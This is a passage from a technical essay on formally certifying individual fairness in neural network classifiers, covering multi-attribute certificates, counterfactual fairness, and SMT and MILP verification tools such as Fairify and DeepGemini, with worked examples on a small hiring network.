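For each attribute considered alone, both values have a 79% share, but these figures average over the other attribute. Ceragioli and Primiero's formal system allows incomplete descriptions of a person, so it can be applied to someone whose second attribute is unknown, but the networks in this literature need a value for every input. If we hold the second attribute fixed and change the first, the share moves between 90% and 75%, so a classifier that reproduced these shares would fail both separate tests as defined above. The example does show that a classifier can be fair on average for each attribute and still be unfair to people with particular combinations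 of attributes.

### Tolerances and missing combinations

Equal labels carry over from one step to the next without loss, but small score gaps accumulate. If each separate certificate allows a gap of ε, the m steps together guarantee only that

|F(x, z) − F(x, z′)| ≤ mε.

A network can reach this limit. Let a, b and c be three binary protected attributes and let the score be 0.40 + 0.05a + 0.05b + 0.05c. Changing any one attribute moves the score by 0.05, so a separate certificate for each attribute holds at a tolerance of 0.05. But the scores for (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are 0.40 and 0.55, a gap of 0.15, and a threshold of 0.5 would give them different decisions.

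A developer could get a joint tolerance of 0.05 from three separate certificates by certifying each attribute at a third of that, about 0.017. This is stricter than necessary, since the effects of different attributes can partly cancel out. A direct proof of the joint property avoids the extra strictness.

Separate certificates still limit k. Under the pairwise rule, m + 1 clusters would require m + 1 scores that are all more than ε apart. These would span more than mε, which m separate certificates rule out. So k(x) is at most m, and the network is (m + 1)-fair. At a tolerance of 0.05, three separate certificates therefore guarantee 4-fairness, while one joint certificate guarantees 2-fairness.

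The chain of single changes can also break because it passes through combinations that the domain excludes. Suppose a lender protects both sex and relationship status, and the domain contains no women recorded as "husband" and no men recorded as "wife". We cannot get from a husband to a wife in two steps, because changing either attribute first gives an excluded combination. If the domain includes unmarried people, we can get there in three steps, from husband to unmarried man to unmarried woman to wife. This chain still guarantees equal labels if every step does, but if each step can change the output by up to ε, the outputs for the husband and wife can differ by 3ε even though only two attributes differ.

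If the domain contains only husbands and wives, no two allowed combinations differ in just one attribute, so both separate certificates hold trivially, even for a network that approves every husband and rejects every wife. In general, separate equal-label certificates guarantee the joint property exactly when every allowed combination can be reached from every other by changing one attribute at a time, passing only through allowed combinations.

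In the census data, relationship status is usually an unprotected input, so changing only a husband's sex produces a woman recorded as "husband". Akash and colleagues acknowledge that trying every combination of protected attributes can create such imaginary people. They exclude this case with a rule of thumb and suggest that generative models could produce more realistic counterfactuals.

Including imaginary people, such as a female husband, does not weaken a certificate, since a proof that covers them also covers everyone real. But a network might fail certification only because of a counterexample that describes nobody real. Excluding imaginary people leaves a husband with no counterpart of the other sex, so the certificate for sex no longer covers husbands or wives. A developer could instead change sex and relationship status together, so that a husband becomes a wife, but this makes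 relationship status part of the protected combination.

A counterexample can also be implausible in its unprotected attributes. One of Biswas and Rajan's counterexamples is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. Such people could exist, but a lender may reasonably prioritize violations that affect more of its customers.

### Whether some attributes differ or all of them

A query about several protected attributes must specify how the two people may differ. Let a and b be binary protected attributes, and consider a network that ignores everything else:

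o = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) − 0.5.

The label is positive if o is above 0. This network computes exclusive-or, since o is 0.5 if exactly one of the two attributes is 1, and −0.5 otherwise. The four combinations of protected attribute values form six pairs.

| Pair of combinations | Attributes that differ | Scores | Label flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | a | −0.5, 0.5 | yes |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | a | 0.5, −0.5 | yes |
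| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | b | −0.5, 0.5 | yes |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | b | 0.5, −0.5 | yes |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | both | −0.5, −0.5 | no |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | both | 0.5, 0.5 | no |

Changing either protected attribute alone flips the label for everyone, but a verifier that examines only pairs in which both attributes differ finds no violation and certifies the network. The query therefore has to cover every pair in which at least one protected attribute differs.

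Biswas and Rajan's written definition requires this, as do the definitions of Galhotra and colleagues and Ma and colleagues. However, the formula that Biswas and Rajan print for their solver requires every protected attribute to differ. With a and b in the same query, the solver would certify the exclusive-or network. This should not affect their published results, because they ran a separate verification for each protected attribute, and with one attribute, requiring some to differ is the same as requiring all to differ. They report that the results were consistent across attributes and print those for one attribute per dataset.

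When fairness means equal labels and every combination of protected values is allowed, the stricter wording causes errors only if at least two protected attributes are binary. For example, if race has three or more values, we can go from a white woman to a black man, then to an Asian woman, then to a white man, changing both sex and race at every step. If none of these steps changes the label, the white woman and the white man get the same one. But many datasets do have two binary protected attributes, such as sex and race in the version of the COMPAS reoffending data that Monjezi and colleagues use.

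### Ninety combinations and intersectional fairness

The census data has 90 combinations of protected attributes (two sexes, five racial categories and nine age bands), which form 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 pairs. The combinations in a pair differ in one attribute in 585 cases, in two attributes in 1,980, and in all three in 1,440. Separate certificates for each attribute directly cover only the 585 pairs, and the other 3,420 depend on the proof that changes one attribute at a time. Adding one more binary attribute would raise the number of combinations to 180 and the number of pairs to 16,110.

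This growth matters most for methods that handle pairs one by one. Checking that one known applicant gets the same label under every protected combination takes only 90 runs, because comparing each label with the first is enough. A solver does not need to list the pairs either. The two-copy encoding treats both protected combinations as variables, so a joint query contains the same two copies of the network as a separate query, although the solver has more possibilities to rule out.

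Research on intersectional fairness studies unfairness that appears only in combinations of attributes, such as unfairness to black women but not to women or black people in general. Most of this work concerns groups. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and Waton, 2019) extends existing group measures from single attributes to combinations and proposes ways to estimate them when some subgroups are small. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) contains a result that resembles the relation between joint and separate certificates. Under its group-based definition, protecting the most specific groups automatically protects every broader group. Without that property, one has to protect the broader groups explicitly too. For the census attributes, this would mean protecting 179 groups instead of 90, because each attribute can either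 take one of its values or remain unspecified (3 × 6 × 10 = 180, minus the case in which all three remain unspecified).

Akash and colleagues say their method does not handle intersectional fairness, which is puzzling because they also say they vary all combinations of protected attributes. They found 20 clusters in some census networks, and age alone could produce at most nine, so more than one attribute must have changed at a time.

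They may mean intersectional fairness in the group sense. Their method compares versions of one person, so it cannot show whether black women receive fewer loans than other groups. But their proposed remedy is to repeat the procedure once for each combination, so they may instead mean that the method counts the outcomes a person could receive but doesn't identify which attributes are responsible. A person might have k(x) = 2 because the network uses sex, because it uses race, or because it treats only black women differently. Running the search for every non-empty subset of the protected attributes would help to distinguish these cases, but it would take seven runs for three attributes and 2^m − 1 for m attributes. On either reading, a 2-fair certificate over all 90 combinations covers black women as individuals, since it limits the gap between a black woman and every other version of her.

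### Removing the protected attributes

The main objection to all these certificates, separate or joint, is still that a network passes automatically if it never receives the protected attributes, even though other inputs can carry the same information. Suppose 80% of a city's white applicants and 20% of its black applicants live in the north, and a lender's network approves exactly those who live there. Its fairness certificate is valid, even though it approves white applicants at four times the rate of black applicants. Galhotra and colleagues give a similar example with age. If older people have higher incomes and savings, software that considers only income and savings will approve a larger share of them.

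Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call the removal of protected attributes "fairness through unawareness" and propose a causal alternative. They ask what prediction a person would have received if the person's race had been different from the start, along with everything that race would have affected. This requires a causal model, which consists of unobserved background variables U and equations that determine every observed variable from its causes. The calculation has three steps. First infer what the known facts about the person imply about U. Then replace the protected attributes A = a with another value a′. Finally recalculate everything that depends on them, including the prediction Ŷ. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every outcome y and every possible a′,

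P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. In a simple model of this, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, let A be 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, let X = U + A be the preference for red cars, and let the accident risk equal U.

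If the insurer predicts risk from X alone, a driver with U = 2 and A = 1 gets a prediction of 3. If the same driver belonged to another race, X and the prediction would both be 2. The insurer therefore charges this driver more because of race, even though it never records race. If it predicts X − A instead, it gets the correct value, 2, in both cases.

The individual fairness test gives the opposite result for both predictors. It holds X at 3 and changes only A, so the prediction from X alone stays at 3 and passes, while the prediction X − A changes from 2 to 3 and fails. An insurer that relied on a certificate would therefore choose the predictor that overcharges drivers because of their race. The two tests agree if the protected attributes affect none of the other inputs, because changing A then does not change X.

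Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attributes do not affect, even indirectly. Few inputs may qualify, since race and sex can influence schooling, income and address. When few do, their method estimates background variables such as aggressiveness and predicts from them.

The weak point of counterfactual fairness is its causal model, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. If the insurer believed that race had no effect on the choice of car, the predictor based on X alone would pass. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. A certificate of counterfactual fairness would be valid only for the chosen causal model, while the individual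 fairness test needs only the network and its input domain.

### Whether race can change while all else stays the same

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has a more basic objection to both approaches. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), she argues that race is not a separate trait that one could switch while the rest of the person stays the same, because racial categories consist partly of social positions and the meanings people attach to them. A neighbourhood, a school or a name can therefore be part of what it is to be black in a particular society, not merely an effect of race. If so, "the same applicant, but white" does not describe a definite person, and a comparison that holds everything else fixed leaves out much of what makes race matter.

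Defenders can reply that the test changes an input to a network, not a person's race. The network receives a number in a field labelled "race". If changing that number changes the output, the network uses the field directly, whatever race may be. Ceragioli and Primiero defend individual fairness on similar grounds. Confirming that a program does not use an attribute requires looking inside it. When the program is opaque, they consider individual fairness the best available substitute because it compares only inputs and outputs.

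This reply seems right to me as far as direct use is concerned, but it concedes the larger question.

A certificate that covers race proves that the network's output does not depend on the race field. An employer or lender using the network may still treat racial groups unjustly, and the choice of the other inputs may affect this more than the race field does.

US employment law draws a similar distinction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which means discriminating against an individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids practices that disadvantage one of these groups, known as disparate impact, unless the employer shows that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The individual fairness test is closer to disparate treatment, since a counterexample shows that changing the protected attribute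 changed the outcome. A certificate is still not a complete defence against a disparate treatment claim, because an employer could deliberately choose a proxy such as postcode to exclude a group. It is hardly relevant to disparate impact, which concerns outcomes across groups. The statute also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests by race, so a correction like X − A, which makes the insurer's prediction counterfactually fair, could be unlawful in hiring.

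## Proof with SMT solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a list of constraints and tries either to find values that satisfy them all or to prove that no such values exist. The constraints can use "and", "or" and "not" to combine statements from a mathematical theory. Here the theory is linear arithmetic, with statements such as 0.2h₁ − h₂ > 0. A typical solver first treats each arithmetic statement as simply true or false and picks a combination that satisfies the logic. An arithmetic procedure then checks whether any numbers fit that combination. If none do, the solver rules out every combination that contains the same conflict and tries again. To certify a network, we write the conditions for a fairness violation as constraints and use the solver to prove that no values satisfy them.

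### The two-copy encoding

A violation involves two versions of one person, so the query contains two copies of the network. For the hiring network, the encoding has five parts, and primes mark the second version.

1. Domain limits: x₁ and x₁′ are whole numbers from 1 to 5, x₃ and x₃′ are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and x₂ and x₂′ are 0 or 1.
2. Equal unprotected inputs: x₁ = x₁′ and x₃ = x₃′.
3. Different protected inputs: x₂ ≠ x₂′.
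4. Network equations: each ReLU becomes a choice between two cases. For h₂, whose inner sum is s₂ = −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃, the constraint is (s₂ ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0) or (s₂ > 0 and h₂ = s₂). The second copy has the same equations with primed variables.
5. Opposite labels: (o > 0 and o′ ≤ 0) or (o ≤ 0 and o′ > 0).

If the solver returns SAT (satisfiable), it has found values for every variable that together describe a counterexample. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such values exist, which certifies the property for the stated domain. UNKNOWN means that the solver reached no verdict, usually because it ran out of time.

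For the hiring network, the query is satisfiable. One solution is x₁ = 1, x₃ = 3, x₂ = 0 and x₂′ = 1, which is the woman with a score of 0.12 and the man with −0.48. If we restrict the interview score to the range from 3 to 5, the query becomes unsatisfiable, and we can follow the proof by hand. The sum inside h₁ is at least 6, so h₁ is always active. That leaves two cases for h₂:

h₂ inactive: o = 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.24x₃ ≥ 1.2

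h₂ active: o = 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.16x₃ ≥ 1.8 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4

The score is positive either way, so everyone in this range gets the job and no two labels can differ. The argument doesn't depend on scores and years being whole numbers, so it also covers an applicant with 2.5 years of experience and infinitely many others whom no table could list.

To check the score-gap definition instead, we replace the fifth part with |o − o′| > ε. For the hiring network, this query is satisfiable at ε = 0.5 and unsatisfiable at ε = 0.6, which is the largest gap in the table.

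Small details of the query affect what a certificate means. With Biswas and Rajan's test for strictly opposite signs, the solver would certify the pair with an interview score of 1 and no experience, even though the woman gets the job and the man, for whom the network outputs exactly 0, does not. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) point out in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* that the domain limits matter too. Networks often receive a category such as race as several inputs, exactly one of which is 1. Without a constraint to enforce this, the solver may return a person with two race inputs set to 1. They also note that a proof about the equations in the query may not hold for the software that runs the network, because the software rounds numbers.

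### Why proofs are expensive

Each ReLU has two cases, so a query with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations. The hiring network has two hidden units, so its query has four ReLUs and up to 16 combinations, but this falls to four once we know that h₁ is always active. The query for a network with 100 hidden units has up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰. Within each combination, every equation is linear and the problem is easy. The solver can often discard many combinations at once, but it is not guaranteed to.

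*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that checking the equal-label definition is coNP-complete for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, so no algorithm is fast on every network unless P = NP. (Wurm calls this property counterfactual fairness, but the definition has no causal model and only changes a protected input.) A violation is easy to confirm because, once we know which units are active in each copy, we can find the two inputs by solving a single linear program. Nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof of fairness for every fair network.

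Wurm shows the hardness by turning any logical formula of a standard form into a network that is fair exactly when the formula has no solution. The first layers compute a number g between 0 and 1, which is 0 for every input if the formula has no solution and reaches 1 for some input otherwise. The network then combines g with a protected input t, also between 0 and 1, to compute u = ReLU(g + t − 1). The first label has a fixed score of 1, and the second has a score of ReLU(2 − 2u). If g is always 0, so is u, and everyone gets the second label. But if g = 1 for some person, u equals t, and changing t from 0 to 1 changes that person's label. A fast fairness checker would therefore also solve logic problems that no one has been able to solve quickly for decades.

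This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to verify. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that checking all pairs of similar inputs was infeasible with 2017 verifiers but had since become feasible. It suggests that networks in practice use far fewer combinations of active units than they could.

### Fairify

Biswas and Rajan built Fairify on Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver. Fairify removes as many ReLUs as possible before passing the query to Z3.

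Fairify first partitions the input domain. It cuts the range of every attribute that has more values than a chosen limit, then combines the pieces into parts. This produced 510 parts for the bank data, 201 for the German credit data and 16,000 for the census data. Certifying the whole network requires a proof for every part, but a violation in any part is enough to show that the network is unfair. Both versions of a person fall in the same part unless a cut runs through a protected attribute, which the published algorithm does not rule out. Such cuts could not create false violations, but a certificate would not cover pairs on opposite sides of a cut.

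Narrower input ranges determine the state of many units. In the hiring network, for applicants with an interview score of 4 or 5 and no experience, the sum inside h₂ is at most −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1, so h₂ is always 0 and Fairify can delete it. The sum inside h₁ is at least 8, so the plain sum can replace its ReLU, leaving no cases to split. Fairify calculates such ranges layer by layer, then runs a small solver query on each unit whose state is still unknown. This pruning is sound because the smaller network gives everyone in the part the same output as the original. On average, it removed between 11% and 96% of the units, depending on the network. The average was 64% for one census network with 45 units, which leaves about 16 units in each copy and up to 2³² combinations instead of 2⁹⁰.

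If Z3 returns no answer within 100 seconds, Fairify uses a heuristic to prune further. It runs the network on 1,000 simulated people and finds the units that never become active. It then deletes those whose recorded magnitudes fall below the fifth percentile for the other units. A person outside the simulation might activate a deleted unit, so a proof that relies on this step holds only for the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the pruned network in place of the original. But each part of the input space has its own pruned version, so a lender would have to run each applicant through the right one.

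Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 networks with 10 to 318 units and gave each network 30 minutes. Fairify decided 19 of them. Z3 alone had decided one in 30 hours, and partitioning without pruning did no better. Fairify's result was a large advance at the time, but it found a violation in every network it decided. When they gave the other six networks an hour each and divided the input space into smaller parts, they found three more violations. Fairify certified none of the 25 networks as a whole, and its UNSAT results covered only parts of the input space. The 30-minute results for five of the networks show how much it could decide.

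| Network | Units | Parts in total | Proved fair | Violation found | Undecided | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (GC4) | 24 | 201 | 199 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank (BM6) | 35 | 510 | 354 | 156 | 0 | 0 |
| Census (AC1) | 45 | 16,000 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 15,971 |
| Census (AC7) | 145 | 16,000 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 15,986 |
| Census (AC4) | 221 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15,992 |

GC4 came closest to a certificate. A lender could use the network for applicants in the 199 fair parts and have a person decide the rest. For the census networks, even partial coverage was not feasible. Fairify took about 64 seconds on each part of AC1, so checking all 16,000 parts would have taken about 12 days, and some would still have been undecided. Three of the seven fair verdicts for AC7 depended on heuristic pruning, so they do not apply to the original network.

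Fairify can complete a proof if the network is simple enough. Zhang and Sun ran it on untrained starting networks for six datasets. Fairify certified every network over its whole domain, taking from 2.3 minutes for the credit data to 38.1 minutes for all 16,000 parts of the census data. The difficulty comes from what a network learns in training as well as from its size.

### Solvers built for neural networks

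Unlike Z3, Marabou has a special method for ReLUs. It is developed by a team from Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. Marabou uses a variant of the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear problems, to adjust the variables until they satisfy the linear constraints. It also repairs any ReLU constraint that the current values break. As it runs, it derives tighter limits for each variable, which can show that a unit is always active or always inactive without splitting the problem. According to the developers' description in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), Marabou can also divide a query into smaller ones and solve them in parallel.

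Biswas and Rajan tried to run fairness queries on Marabou and similar solvers through a common interface, but the interface accepted only one network input per query. Joining the two copies of the network into a single larger one, which *CertiFair* (2022) calls a product network, avoids this problem. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the same idea in *DeepGemini*, with Marabou as the solver. Their copies share the unprotected inputs, so the second part of the encoding is unnecessary. They prove that the original network is fair if and only if both halves of the joined network always predict the same class.

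DeepGemini's formula treats ties in the opposite way from Fairify's. It requires one class to score strictly higher than all others in both copies, so it fails when two classes tie for the top score, even if both versions of the person have identical scores. At a tie, DeepGemini's test can therefore report a violation that does not exist, while Fairify's can miss a real one.

Xie and colleagues certified networks, but for narrower questions. They looked for age bias among people who have a house in the German credit data, and for race bias among women under 25 in the COMPAS reoffending data. They took a fair and a biased version of each dataset from other researchers' earlier work and trained 120 networks with four hidden layers, half of them on the biased versions. Marabou found counterexamples in 71 networks and proved the other 49 fair for the group in question, with no timeouts. But verification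 time rose steeply with network size. For the networks trained on biased COMPAS data, increasing the number of units per layer from 10 to 30 raised the average time from 2 seconds to 226.

For wider domains, DeepGemini computes a fairness score, the share of the input space it has proved fair. If a region contains a violation or remains undecided, the tool splits it in two and tries again, so the score is a lower bound that rises with time. After 30 minutes on COMPAS networks with five hidden layers, the score averaged 51%, against 27% for Libra, an earlier tool that works with bounds. Real people are not spread evenly over the input space, so a score of 51% does not mean that the network treats 51% of defendants fairly. Ma and colleagues consider DeepGemini limited in scalability and Fairify more efficient. The original experiments used different networks and tested different properties,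 so they cannot settle this.

Athavale and colleagues certified whole trained networks, but for a weaker definition of fairness. They count a label flip only if the network assigns one of the two labels a probability, called its confidence, above a threshold κ. With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes almost nothing. At that threshold, Marabou proved a German credit network with up to 50 units fair for gender in 10 seconds and for age in 11. Because the method approximates the function that produces the probabilities, the guarantee applies to confidence above 0.51 once the error bound is included. The network may have been easy to certify because it had learned little. Its accuracy was 71%, and always predicting "good" would do almost as well because 70% of the people in the dataset are good credit risks.

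Their COMPAS network was less fair. For ethnicity, Marabou took 26 seconds to find a violation with confidence above 0.99. Proving that none exists above 0.999 took 171 minutes, about 400 times as long. A certificate with such a high threshold covers only people about whom the network is almost certain, and there may be very few of them.

### What has improved since Fairify

The clearest progress has been in finding violations. Huang and colleagues use concolic testing, which alternates between running the network and solving constraints. Each run shows which units a given person activates. The solver then looks for an input that would activate a different set, and the next run uses that input. On Fairify's 25 networks, their single-copy tool PyCT started from known people, changed only the protected attribute, and found violations in 23. Fairify found violations in 19, but the comparison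 is not quite even, because some of PyCT's runs took much longer than 30 minutes, and Fairify found three of the same violations when it had an hour. PyCT found none in GC4, where Fairify had found violations in two of the 201 parts. Together, the two tools found violations in 24 of the 25 networks and left only GC5, a German credit network, undecided. Nearly all of these networks were unfair, so Fairify's speed had little to do with its failure to certify them.

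To test whether their method could also prove fairness, Huang and colleagues made five German credit networks fair by setting every weight on the age input to zero. PyFair, their two-copy tool, proved two of them fair within the 30-minute limit, one in 40 seconds and the other in 1,798 seconds, and timed out on the other three. Anyone can see from the weights that age has no effect, because both copies carry out identical calculations, but PyFair explores the copies' activation patterns without using this fact.

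*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks the difference between the two copies. It bounds the gap between each unit's values in the two copies and, if the result is too loose, splits the problem according to whether the gap is positive or negative. In the hiring network, bounding each applicant's score separately over the whole domain with simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −2.1 to 3.3, which would allow a gap of 5.4 between a man and a woman. Bounding the gap directly gives a much tighter result. Being male raises h₁ by exactly 0.5 and h₂ by between 0 and 0.7, so the man's score minus the woman's lies between −0.6 and 0.1, which are the true extremes in the table. In the networks with zero weights on age, every gap would be 0 from the first layer on, so the proof would be immediate.

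Fukuda and colleagues tested their tool on 817 problems, mostly from image recognition and aircraft collision avoidance. It solved more of them than methods that split on individual units. They did not test it on fairness, and the tool is incomplete, unlike an SMT solver.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, change the network instead of the solver. Their networks consist of two-input logic gates, so every value is 0 or 1 and the two-copy query needs no arithmetic. They searched for the lowest confidence above which each network is fair with respect to gender or ethnicity. Within an eight-hour limit, the search succeeded for every network except the German credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. For a small German credit network, the solver also proved fairness for age at every confidence level. The networks receive numbers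 such as age in at most 20 buckets, so the certificates apply to the bucketed inputs. This approach could help a lender choose a new model, but it does not help certify a ReLU network already in use.

Akash and colleagues present the SMT query as one way to check 2-fairness, but they produce their own certificates by encoding the two copies as a mixed-integer linear program.

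## Proof with mixed-integer linear programming

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression, such as 3x + 2y, subject to linear constraints. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some of the variables must also be whole numbers. To certify a network, we put the two-copy encoding into the constraints and maximise the gap between the two scores. An SMT solver checks whether any gap exceeds ε, whereas a MILP solver searches for the largest gap. If the MILP solver proves that the largest gap is at most ε, the network meets the tolerance for everyone in the domain.

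### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

A ReLU is not linear, but a single on/off variable is enough to describe it. The usual encoding comes from Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, and Dijkstra (2021), in *A New Metric for Verifying Individual Fairness in Deep Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis, explains it step by step. Let s be the sum inside a unit. We split it into a positive part h, which is the unit's output, and a negative part n:

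s = h − n, with h ≥ 0 and n ≥ 0.

This alone does not determine h. If s is 0.7, the correct split is h = 0.7 and n = 0, but h = 1.7 and n = 1 also satisfies the equation. We therefore add a variable t, which must be 0 or 1, and two constraints:

h ≤ U·t

n ≤ L·(1 − t)

Here s is between −L and U. If t is 1, n must be 0, so h = s and the unit is on. If t is 0, h must be 0 and the unit is off. Larger values of U and L are also correct but make the problem slower to solve, so Dijkstra calculates tight limits by solving a small optimisation problem for each unit, one layer at a time. Categories are easy to encode. If a network has five inputs for race, each must be 0 or 1 and their sum must be 1.

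### The largest gap in the hiring network

Let the first copy of the hiring network score a woman and the second a man with the same interview score and experience. The unit h₁ is always on, so each copy needs only one on/off variable, for h₂. Being male adds 0.1 to the score through h₁, so the woman's score minus the man's is

o − o′ = (h₂′ − h₂) − 0.1.

The sum inside h₂ lies between −1.0 and 1.8 for women and between −0.3 and 2.5 for men, which gives the limits L and U for each copy.

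A MILP solver usually starts with a relaxation, in which the on/off variables can take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem an ordinary linear program, which is easy to solve. The relaxation still allows every real pair of applicants, so its maximum is at least as large as the true maximum. For the hiring network, the relaxed maximum is about 0.79, reached for instance at an interview score of 2 and one year of experience. The man's h₂′ should be 0.7 there, but the constraints allow it to reach 0.89 when t′ is about 0.36. Running the real network on this pair gives scores of 1.04 and 0.44, a gap of 0.6. The largest gap is therefore between 0.6 and about 0.79.

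The solver narrows the range by splitting the problem on t′. If the man's unit is off, h₂′ is 0 and the woman's score is at least 0.1 below the man's. If the unit is on, h₂′ equals the sum inside it, which is 0.7 more than the sum inside the woman's unit. Since h₂ is never less than its own sum, h₂′ − h₂ is at most 0.7 and the gap is at most 0.6. This bound matches the gap already found, so the maximum is 0.6.

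This one calculation gives the result for every tolerance. The network passes at 0.6 or above and fails below that. An SMT solver would need a new query for each tolerance.

We cannot tell from the maximum gap whether any labels flip. Twenty-one pairs have the maximum gap of 0.6, and the solver could return any of them. They include the pair with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, where only the woman gets the job, and the pair with an interview score of 5 and five years of experience, where both get it.

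To check labels, we can instead maximise the woman's score over all pairs in which the man's score is at most 0. The maximum is 0.56, at an interview score of 2 and four years of experience, so a flip exists. Maximising the man's score where the woman's is at most 0 gives −0.64, so there is no pair in which only the man gets the job. This method also handles a score of exactly 0 correctly, even though a MILP cannot contain a strict inequality such as o > 0.

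### What a timeout leaves

With hundreds of on/off variables, the solver may run out of time before the largest gap it has found matches the upper bound it has proved. It then reports both, and the true maximum lies between them. With a tolerance of 0.05, there are three possible results.

| Largest gap found | Proved bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | Certificate |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | Counterexample |
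| 0.01 | 0.60 | Undecided |

In the last case the solver has found no violation, but it has not ruled out a gap of 0.60. Only the bound can certify a network. This result is still more informative than the "unknown" that Biswas and Rajan record when Z3 runs out of time, because it proves that no gap exceeds 0.60.

A bound very close to the fairness tolerance needs care. Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi note in *FETA* (2022) that solvers tend to use floating-point approximations, which can make results numerically unstable. Akash and colleagues used a convergence tolerance of 0.0001, so a bound of 0.04999 would be weak evidence that a network meets a fairness tolerance of 0.05. Z3 avoids floating-point error in linear arithmetic by calculating with exact fractions.

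Akash and colleagues state that a network is 2-fair if and only if the output of the MILP is at most ε. This is true of the exact maximum, but they stop the solver after 100 seconds and acknowledge that their certification is "bounded to a time-out". Their results table lists how many violations the solver found and how quickly, but not the bounds it proved. A network with no violations in that table could therefore be certified or undecided.

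### A problem with comparing the largest outputs

A more serious problem is that the encoding Akash and colleagues published can miss a reversed label. It takes the largest output of each copy, F₁ and F₂, and maximises |F₁ − F₂|. Suppose a network outputs the probabilities of hiring and rejecting an applicant, and gives (0.8, 0.2) for a woman and (0.2, 0.8) for a man with the same unprotected attributes. The largest output is 0.8 for both, so the difference is 0 although the label reverses.

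The encoding underestimates the gap whenever the two applicants get different labels, even if their outputs are not perfectly mirrored. Let p and q be their probabilities of being hired. If both are above 0.5 or both are below it, the labels agree and the largest outputs differ by |p − q|, which is the true gap. If one is above and the other below, which is when accuracy matters most, the largest outputs differ by |p + q − 1|, which is smaller than the true gap. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, for example, the encoding gives a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

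Certificates from this encoding are not valid, but counterexamples still are, because the largest outputs can never differ by more than the largest difference between matching outputs. The problem disappears if the network has only one output, since that output is always the largest. Biswas and Rajan give solver conditions for one and two outputs and used both in their evaluation. Akash and colleagues took their 20 networks from the same collection, so some of those networks may be affected. The remedy is to compare the first output with the first, the second with the second, and so on, as Benussi and colleagues suggest for networks with more than two classes.

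The printed equations differ from the definition of 2-fairness in two other ways. They leave out the softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities, although Akash and colleagues describe the tolerance as 5% of the predicted score. They also apply a ReLU in every layer, apparently including the last. In the hiring network, this would raise the man's score from −0.48 to 0, so the gap between him and the woman who scored 0.12 would shrink from 0.6 to 0.12. The software may not follow the printed equations on either point.

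Akash and colleagues credit their tolerance of 0.05 to Fairify. But in Fairify, Biswas and Rajan use ε to limit how much inputs may differ, and their solver query compares labels, not scores. They also set a "tolerance level" of 5%, but use it to decide which units to prune. An output tolerance of 0.05 therefore needs a separate justification, such as how much a difference of five percentage points would matter to a loan applicant.

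### Certificates with a learned similarity metric

To account for proxies for a protected attribute, such as postcode, Benussi and colleagues learn from data which people to treat as similar. They train a linear model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. The model's weights show which directions in the input space carry information about that attribute. The distance they use to compare people, a type of Mahalanobis distance, ignores differences along these directions.

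If postcode were the only input that helped predict race, two applicants who differed only in postcode would be at distance 0. A certificate would then limit the gap between their scores. If the prediction used both postcode and income, the distance would ignore only the combination of the two that predicts race. But a linear model can miss more complicated proxies, and the distance also ignores inputs that predict race even when a lender may have good reason to use them.

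The certificate covers every two people whose distance is within the similarity allowance. Benussi and colleagues measure the gap in probabilities, so they also have to encode the sigmoid, which is curved. They divide the input range into pieces and bound the curve in each piece with one straight line above it and one below. Between −2 and −1, for example, the sigmoid bends upwards, so the line joining its endpoints lies above it and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it, both within about 0.012 of the curve. With 32 grid points, the largest error over the range from −5 to 5 is around 0.00001. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its encoding is exact.

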